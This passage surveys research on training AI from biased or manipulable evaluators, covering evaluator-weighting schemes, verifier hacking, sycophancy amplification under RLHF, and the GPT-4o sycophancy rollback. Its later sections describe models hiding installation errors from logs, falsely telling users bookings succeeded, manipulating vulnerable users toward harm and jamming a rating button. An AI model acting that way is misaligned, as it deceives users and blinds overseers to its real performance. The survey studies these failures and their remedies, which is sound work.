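Checking evaluators' scores against independent facts might expose a bias that most of them share, which comparing the evaluators with one another cannot do. For example, a camera in the office building might record whether each parcel arrived. Nobody has time to watch all the footage, but someone can check one trip in ten. Ghasemi and Crowley's method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), uses occasional checks like these to determine how much each evaluator's scores count.

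The facts behind the checks, which they call *axioms*, include safety limits, physical constants and facts of logic. An axiom covers far less than the latent reward, so the learner uses the checks only to judge the evaluators, not to learn its task.

### How the weights change

The learner starts by giving each of its M evaluators the same weight, 1/M. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The learner acts and receives a score yₘ from every evaluator m.
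2. With a small probability, usually 10% in the experiments, it also receives the result of a check, z.
3. If there was a check, it works out each evaluator's loss, ℓₘ = |yₘ − z|, and multiplies that evaluator's weight by e^(−ηℓₘ), where η is the update rate. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It trains on the weighted average of the scores, Σₘ wₘyₘ.

The last step works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, because the weighted average simply takes the place of the reward.

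Eight of the ten evaluators in the previous section are biased and rank the bad option above the good one. If each biased evaluator has a loss of 1 at every check, each honest one has a loss of 0, and η = 0.5, then each check multiplies a biased evaluator's weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, before rescaling.

| Checks so far | Total weight of the two honest evaluators | Total weight of the eight biased evaluators |
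|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Only the honest evaluators give the good option a 1, and only the biased ones give the bad option a 1, so these weights are also the two options' weighted scores. The good option moves ahead after three checks. After twelve, the biased evaluators have less than 1% of the weight. With a 10% chance of a check at each step, twelve checks take about 120 steps.

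The learner does not go back and correct what it has already learned. In the version for repeated choices among fixed options, the early scores stay in each option's average, so the learner's behaviour recovers later than its weights.

### When the biased evaluators lose their weight

The guarantee rests on a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call *informational dominance*. Every biased evaluator's expected loss must exceed every honest evaluator's by at least some margin g, which must be greater than 0. With B biased and H honest evaluators, the biased ones' total weight after n checks is then at most

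(B/H) · e^(−ηgn).

In the example, B/H = 4 and g = 1, so the bound after twelve checks is 4e^(−6), or just under 0.01. The formula uses n, the number of checks, because the weights change only at checks. Ghasemi and Crowley write t instead, which suggests time steps. At a 10% check rate, the bound takes ten times as many steps to fall as it would if every step were checked.

The size of the biased majority has little effect on the number of checks needed, but the margin has a much larger one. If 98 of 100 evaluators were biased, 17 checks would bring their weight below 1%. With eight of ten biased and a margin of 0.1, it would take 120 checks, or about 1,200 steps.

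### Three tests with a biased majority

The first test uses the grid with the worthless square that biased evaluators score at 10. The true rewards are 20 for reaching a goal in the corner, −50 for stepping into one of four lava squares in the middle and −0.1 for an ordinary step. The same biased evaluators, 80% of the total, score lava at only −1. Learners trained on the mean or median score headed for the worthless square, while the ESA learner learned to behave safely.

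The check in this test returns −50 when the learner steps into lava. A biased evaluator then has a loss of 49, and with η = 0.5 a single check multiplies its weight by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But the learner has to step into lava about ten times, on average, before the first check. A real robot would need a safer test, such as asking evaluators to score recordings of past accidents.

In the second test, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to move forward as fast as possible. Eight of ten evaluators were "lazy" and gave lower scores the faster it moved. A standard learner stood still, while the ESA learner reached a speed above 2.0 and did about as well as one trained on the latent reward.

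It is unclear what this result shows, because Ghasemi and Crowley describe the check in two ways. In one, it tests whether the robot is moving forward when it makes an effort, which is easy to check but gives only partial information about the reward. But their table of settings lists the internal signal as the latent reward itself. In that case, the learner received the true reward on about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps. The experiment would still show that the learner can identify the honest evaluators through its weights, but not that a partial check is enough.

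The third test was a repeated choice among ten options over 5,000 steps, with ten evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased evaluators:

- With no biased evaluators, ESA had slightly more regret than Dawid and Skene's method.
- With 20% to 80% biased, ESA's regret stayed low throughout.
- With 100% biased, every method failed.

ESA also coped with noisy checks, though its regret rose with the noise. Raising the update rate from 0.5 to 2 helped little.

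In some further versions, bias spread between evaluators through a network, and ESA isolated the evaluators that had become biased. In others, biased evaluators adjusted their scores to regain weight and ended up with a bias close to zero.

Ghasemi and Crowley also compared ESA with a learner that imitated the majority of evaluators. ESA earned a reward of about 2.13 and the imitator about 0.94, although they do not say in which environment. The imitator was bound to do badly because it was designed to copy the majority, which was biased. None of the rival methods in these tests had access to the checks. A fairer comparison would use a version of Dawid and Skene's method that treats the checked answers as known, which would probably also identify the honest minority.

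Ghasemi and Crowley report that when every evaluator is biased, all the weights go to zero and ESA falls back on a random policy instead of pursuing what the evaluators favour. Their published algorithm cannot do this, because it rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every check. Ten equally biased evaluators would each keep a weight of 0.1, and the learner would train on their biased average. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to skip the rescaling or stop training when every evaluator's loss is high.

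### Biases that the checks miss

ESA can detect a bias only if it affects the scores that the learner checks. Suppose eight evaluators always report correctly whether a parcel arrived, because the camera would expose a lie, but score deliveries to their own office too highly. Their loss is 0 at every check, so they keep 80% of the weight however many checks there are. The margin g is 0, so the bound on their weight stays at 4, which is uninformative because the weight cannot exceed 1.

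The grid test avoids this problem because the same evaluators lie about both the lava and the worthless square. If they had scored the lava honestly, no check would have caught their lies about the square.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, take up a related problem, evaluators that are honest in some situations and biased in others. Their new method, CESA-LinUCB, replaces each evaluator's single weight with a trust score that depends on the situation. If x is a list of numbers describing the situation, the trust score is

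1 / (1 + e^(−θₘ·x)),

where the learner adjusts θₘ after each check according to whether evaluator m's score matched the result. A check therefore changes how much the learner trusts that evaluator in similar situations.

In the main experiment, two of ten evaluators were honest, three scored honestly in half of all situations and reversed their scores in the other half, and five scored everything at about 1. The learner's regret levelled off at about 100, while the regret of a learner using the median score rose above 1,900. Checking 5% of steps worked about as well as checking all of them, but checking fewer than 1% was not enough.

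This result is less impressive than the victory over an 80% "hostile majority" that Ghasemi and Crowley describe. The five evaluators that score everything at 1 favour no action, so the average misleads only where the three part-time liars outweigh the two honest evaluators. The learner also gave the part-time liars about as little weight as those five, although the liars' scores were truthful half the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the learner learned *when* to trust them.

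The method also needs checks in the situations where evaluators are biased. Ghasemi and Crowley give the example of an evaluator that is honest about mathematics but tells you what you want to hear about politics. Political claims are often harder to check than mathematical ones, but if all the checks were about mathematics, the learner would have no evidence about how far to trust this evaluator on politics.

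Developers can make selective honesty harder by hiding the checks among ordinary tasks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to do this with people paid to compare language-model outputs. The company cannot see how much effort an annotator makes, so it pays a bonus for passing a test on "golden questions". The researchers conclude that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In an experiment with paid annotators, such questions revealed people's behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which answer to pick.

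Adding golden questions reduces the company's loss only slowly, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. The loss is measured against what the company could achieve if it chose the annotator's effort directly. With n golden questions, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces it about fourteenfold.

The two requirements also conflict. Many comparisons have no certain answer, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no true label to check each annotator against. A question with an obvious answer may stand out, and how people answer it is weak evidence of their biases on questions where reasonable people disagree.

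### Evaluators that want influence

Ghasemi and Crowley also claim that ESA forces strategic evaluators to be honest. Suppose the check is right on average but typically off by σ. An evaluator that reports the latent reward exactly then has an average loss of σ. If another evaluator's scores are on average δ away from the latent reward, its loss is at least δ − σ. To keep up with the honest evaluator, it needs

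δ − σ ≤ σ, so δ ≤ 2σ.

In what Ghasemi and Crowley call a "Truthful Nash Equilibrium", an evaluator with a larger bias loses its influence, and they regard one with a smaller bias as harmless.

But a bias below 2σ can still do harm. If two options are worth 1 and 0, an evaluator can reverse their order by lowering the better option's score and raising the worse option's score by just over 0.5 each. The theorem rules this out only if σ is below 0.25.

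The argument also assumes that the check is an unbiased estimate of the latent reward. That assumption is hard to reconcile with treating an axiom as a simple fact that covers only part of what matters. The camera shows that a parcel arrived, but not whether another office needed it more. If the check is biased, ESA gives more weight to evaluators that share the bias. For example, if the person who reviews the footage counts parcels dropped in the corridor as delivered, ESA will give less weight to the honest evaluators.

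The algorithm also gives dishonest evaluators little reason to reform. An evaluator that becomes honest has the same expected loss as the other honest ones from then on, so its weight relative to theirs tends to stop falling but not to recover.

Even a well-meaning evaluator can lower its expected loss by exaggerating if the loss is the absolute error. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a check will show success (z = 1) rather than failure (z = 0). Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.3. With squared error, the honest report has the lower expected loss, 0.21 against 0.3.

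Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) had already noted in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that the classic algorithms for learning from experts do not make honesty the best strategy for experts that want influence. ESA uses one of these algorithms, multiplicative weights, as its update rule.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives a method that guarantees honesty. N experts forecast a series of T events, and each wants the learner to select it as often as possible in future. Before each new event, the learner goes through every past event, picks one expert at random for each, and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss on that event. It then follows the expert with the fewest points.

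An expert's forecast affects only its own chance of a penalty, and an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, so honesty is the best strategy however far ahead the expert plans. The learner's regret grows only about as fast as √(TN). However, each expert must regard the events as independent, and the learner must find out the truth after every event, whereas ESA checks only a few.

### Peer prediction

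If no checks are available, *peer prediction* may still give evaluators a reason to be honest. It scores each answer by how well it helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read then scores

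log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

If reading the answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the score is −0.92. Honest and informative answers should score well because the expert learns something from them about the world that the other participants also know.

In the main experiment, the researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, yet its scores worked better as a training signal than the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion.

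Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the correct answer by itself, so what it reads makes little difference, while a weak one has to rely on what it reads. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to a weak expert's predictions and earns a lower score.

The theory assumes that all participants and experts agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption for large, diverse groups whose beliefs come from the same population. Their theorems show that no participant gains by being the only one to lie, but do not cover groups that lie together.

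This is a serious gap when most evaluators are biased. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half or more of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Among the robot's ten evaluators, each biased evaluator agrees with seven others, while each honest evaluator agrees with only one. An expert that takes their answers at face value would score the biased evaluators higher.

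Peer prediction may not reduce the number of checks needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared spot checks alone with spot checks combined with peer prediction. For every general peer prediction method it considered, spot checks alone made honesty the best choice with no more access to the truth than the combination needed. The comparison is old and concerns simple reports, so it may not fully apply to language models, but it favours putting effort into better checks.

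### Aggregation that resists manipulation

Another approach is to combine people's judgements using a *strategyproof* rule, under which nobody gains by lying. Suppose three people want the robot to come at 9:00, 10:00 and 14:00. The mean is 11:00, but if the third person claims to want 17:00, it moves to 12:00, closer to what they want. The median stays at 10:00, and the third person can move it only by asking for a time before 10:00, which makes the result worse for them.

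*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods for people with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic person can ruin the result for everyone by overstating a preference about something that nobody really cares about.

In the worst case, however, any strategyproof RLHF method does k times worse than the policy with the highest average satisfaction, where k is the number of people. The proof uses a classic result about voting. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person, whom everyone else may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, which everyone may dislike.

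Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can vary those features independently. Their algorithm estimates each person's weights, takes the median for each feature and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. A person can still gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons.

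Other work confirms how restrictive strategyproofness is. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that, with five or more options and an even number of people, no rule for combining people's rankings into one can be strategyproof while treating everyone equally and respecting unanimous preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) focuses on *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. People gain nothing by lying about their ranking, because it counts only if they are picked, and then the rule follows it exactly.

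None of these rules corrects for a biased majority, because they are designed to satisfy people's preferences, not to find a hidden truth. The median still matches the eight biased evaluators. Random dictatorship does better, picking the good option 20% of the time, but ESA does far better still with a dozen informative checks.

### Rewards that a program can verify

The most direct solution is to replace evaluators with a program that checks every answer. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), rewards based on such checks, called *verifiable rewards*, have driven recent progress in models that reason step by step, and the checks are exact in mathematics and code.

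Models can still exploit a check that is too lenient. To measure this effect, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* started from rules that a program can check exactly and built seven versions of the checker, each with one fault. Models trained with one lenient version ended up with less true reward than models trained with the exact checker in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. Models exploited a second lenient version even more.

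*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model, whose reward from an imperfect checker rose while its answers became less correct. Correcting the training with a separate audit reversed this trend. Like ESA, this approach uses an easily obtained signal for most of the training and adds a more reliable check. But ESA could not have helped here, because it only shifts weight between sources, and a single checker always has a weight of 1.

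## When the learner changes its evaluators' judgement

Evaluators make some mistakes on their own, because of biases like the one that eight of the robot's ten evaluators share. The learner can also cause mistakes, because people score what they believe happened, and their beliefs depend on what they see. The learner's actions affect both what happens and what people see.

Write the score for an action a as

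f(a) = J(o(a), b(a)),

where o(a) is what the evaluator sees, b(a) is what the evaluator believes when giving the score, and J turns the two into a number. Training raises f. Doing the task better usually raises it, but so does anything else that improves what the evaluator sees or believes.

Suppose the manager gives 1 point whenever they believe that a parcel arrived. A robot that delivers 80% of its parcels and reports every failure averages 0.8. A robot that delivers nothing and shows "delivered" on its screen after every trip averages 0.95 if the manager believes the screen 95% of the time. Training therefore favours the false message. The robot doesn't need to intend to deceive, because reinforcement learning repeats whatever earned a high score, including accidents. Nor does it need a separate reward for influence, like the one Jaques and colleagues used, because influencing the manager's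 belief already raises its score.

A learner can raise its score without doing better work in three ways:

- It can tell evaluators what they like. The robot plays a message praising the manager's choice of route, and the manager presses green.
- It can hide or dress up what evaluators cannot check, as the false screen does.
- It can alter the evaluators or the scoring process. The robot might persuade the manager that the far office no longer needs parcels, or jam the green button.

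These need different defences. A camera in the corridor would expose the false screen, but flattery works even on a manager who sees everything, and even perfect judgement doesn't help a manager whose button is jammed.

### How training amplifies a liking for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals, and works out when RLHF makes it more common.

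RLHF usually limits how far training can move a model from where it started. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the model before RLHF, and KL is the same measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that the influence reward uses. The constant β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The best policy under this objective is

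π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)).

In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Each answer either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ > m₀.

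Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their comparisons scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. If this gap is the same for every pair, e^(0.41β) is about 1.5^β, and a model that agreed with the user's mistake 20% of the time before RLHF changes as follows:

| β | Odds of agreement multiply by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
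| 10 | 57.7 | 94% |

Training has turned a mild preference among the evaluators into near-constant agreement by the model. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, β = 5 would raise this to 7%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that is confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks.

When scores vary within each group, the group with the higher average score does not always become more common. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β = 0.5, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1.65, so training makes agreement less common. With β = 2, training pushes harder towards high scores, and the few very persuasive agreeing answers raise m₁ to 41, while m₀ is 7.4, so agreement becomes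 much more common.

With weak training, only the average scores matter, and the paper traces these back to people's comparisons. The effect on agreement depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so a majority preference for agreement isn't always enough to increase it. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, and weak training reduces agreement.

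The researchers tested the direction of the effect by drawing N answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N led to more agreement on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and to less on the others. The exact formulas assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so real training may not match them.

The paper also conjectures, but does not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the misconceptions in the prompt. Thumbs-up buttons in chat programs collect this kind of rating.

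### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

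The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the reward signal from users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the changes, so the ratings' contribution is likely but unproven. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

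According to the account, the standard tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and release the model.

Those trials measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that had helped to train it. A model that has learned to please its raters will tend to pass a test of whether raters are pleased. OpenAI has since said that it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when the metrics are good.

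### How much models flatter, and what it does to users

Later studies suggest that the problem extended well beyond one update. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models for what they call social sycophancy, meaning too much protection of the user's self-image. This includes cases with no factual error to correct. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, they compared the models' answers with people's:

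| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

Some of this may be politeness, and Cheng and colleagues accept that validation can comfort people. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for the results of their second test, which used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and in 48% of cases the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong. Any consistent moral view would favour one side, so this measure does not depend on whose morals are correct, though it does depend on how faithfully GPT-4o rewrote the stories.

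The study also found that datasets of human preferences reward social sycophancy. That fits the small overall preference for agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, since training can amplify even a small preference.

Flattery also affects the evaluators. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, then read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight rounds.

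| Effect of the sycophantic AI, relative to the other one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they intended, not whether they later apologised.

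In these experiments, telling people what they liked to hear also changed them as evaluators. Someone who has become more convinced that they were right is a worse judge of the advice that convinced them, so asking them to rate the conversation again, more carefully, would not necessarily reveal the problem.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators who dislike flattery can still misjudge work they cannot fully see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the model sees everything and the evaluator sees only part. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log is blank, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

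Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −5, because hidden errors are harder to fix. The evaluator thinks a blank log means a hidden failure only 10% of the time, so it values a blank log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

| What the assistant does | True average | Average as the evaluator sees it |
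|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

RLHF fits its reward model to the right-hand column, so the assistant learns to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding an error looks better than showing it unless the evaluator thinks at least 80% of blank logs conceal a failure.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. They call this *overjustification* and hiding errors *deceptive inflation*.

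Their main theorem is that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong in this setting. Let J be a policy's true average reward and J_obs its average reward as the evaluator sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly best, and no truly best policy looks equally good. The policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

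The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It also assumes that evaluators don't know the policy they are judging. An ideal evaluator who knew that policy exactly would expect hidden failures at the right rate, and J_obs would equal J. Real evaluators may learn to expect tricks, but only after the tricks are common enough to notice.

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues tested a reward model that accounts for what the evaluator could see and probably believed. It led to the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, a hidden-error case, because the evaluator's feedback was consistent with several different sets of preferences, some of which favour hiding errors, and more feedback of the same kind could not show which set was right.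 The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which was possible only because the evaluator was simulated.

### More convincing without being more correct

Time limits have a similar effect to a partial log. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people who have only a few minutes to judge. They compared models with 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the models wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one.

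| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | Wrong outputs judged correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed after RLHF, but they argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs from before RLHF, so laziness does not explain the result. One method had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these models.

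In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. They examined the study's code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, and in about 86–88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better. In the programming task, the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

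Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer base model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but may not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup.

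Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, so the finding that readers and students were more easily misled still holds for these particular models. That finding is weak evidence about RLHF when both the model and the reward model have the information they need, but better evidence about the situation Lang and colleagues describe, where whoever supplies the reward cannot check the work.

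The critics accept the general danger. They say training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in practice, and they distinguish it from training on paid annotators' judgements.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

In an experiment that also used user feedback, a model learned to treat some people differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated the conversations. Training then made the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

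The researchers used four kinds of conversation, which between them cover all three ways of changing a judgement:

- In conversations about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, including support for violence.
- In conversations like therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, in users who would reward this.
- When a booking system failed, it learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip.
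- When users asked whether to do something risky, it learned to encourage them if acting on the advice would make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. One user skipped a dose of essential medication after a transplant, felt wonderful and said so.

Most worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users were open to such tactics, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

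A model can raise its average score by manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative answer gains 1 point from each of them but loses 1 point with anyone else. Manipulating everyone changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while manipulating only the vulnerable users changes it by +0.02. If the model can tell the two groups apart, ratings from the other 98% don't discourage the manipulation, because they concern different conversations. An average over all users would also hardly reveal the problem.

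The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers mixed in safety training, the models did better on safety tests but kept most of their harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the models sometimes then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

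The main weakness is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of users to give such feedback. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people. But a real system would also have to recognise those people from what they write, and the cues may be less clear than in simulated conversations.

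### Asking about an action the learner did not take

*Decoupled approval* deals with interference in the scoring process more directly than the other proposed remedies. In this method, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the learner draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and receives feedback on the other.

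Suppose the robot can either deliver a parcel, which the manager rates 1, or jam the green button, which the manager rates 0. While the button is jammed, every rating reads 5. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, jamming earns 5 and delivering earns 1, so it learns to jam the button.

Now suppose it asks about a separately drawn action, and its policy still jams the button half the time. The average ratings are then

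- delivering: ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3
- jamming: ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5.

The jammed button raises both ratings, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer jamming, and the manager's honest opinion determines which is higher. This protection is weaker if the robot already jams the button nearly every time, because both averages are then close to 5 and the difference due to that opinion almost disappears.

The experiments compared this method with standard reinforcement learning, with learners that were evaluated on the action they had just taken, and with a learner that was penalized whenever a detector flagged tampering. A trained network supplied the approval in place of a person, so the experiments tested the learning rule but not whether people can reliably judge actions that nobody carried out.

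Decoupling does little about flattery. A person has to read a language model's answer to judge it, so any flattery in the answer can affect the judgement whether or not the model also sent that answer to somebody.

### Penalties for agreement

The correction proposed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

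λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}.

In the example where people prefer agreement 60% of the time, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the gap in scores. The model then agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, the same as before training. The paper proves that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the original model, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. This correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there.

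The paper does not test this penalty, but it cites an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that detects agreement and a way to tell which of the users' beliefs are false. During training, a model may also learn to support the user in ways the program misses, for example by selecting facts that suit the user's view.

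In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested a five-part reward, one part of which penalised vague answers and answers that repeated the user's opinion. They paired each question with two passages of evidence that supported opposite answers, then added messages in which a user claimed authority and insisted on one answer. The reward favoured the answer that the evidence had supported without pressure from a user. The penalty for repeating the user's opinion applied even when the user was right, so the other parts of the reward had to counteract it in those cases.

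This reduced sycophancy in all five base models they trained. On a separate test, where a user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points, although the training had included no prompts of that form. Because the five parts worked together, we can't tell from this figure what a penalty for agreement would achieve alone. In an early version, the model learned to give short, evasive answers, and the researchers had to add a preliminary stage of training and a tighter limit on how far the model could change.

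Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, train models to decide explicitly, before answering, whether to ask for clarification, go along with the user or contradict them. Training penalizes the models for going along with a misleading suggestion. This reduced sycophancy in three models across 11 languages without making them worse at their tasks. Training used simulated users and information about which of their suggestions were misleading. Developers who train on real conversations usually don't have that information.

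### Waiting for the outcome

Another response is to collect feedback after the user has seen the outcome. A traveller who arrives at a hotel and finds no reservation will not give the booking assistant a thumbs-up. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not report a test of this in either of its two statements.

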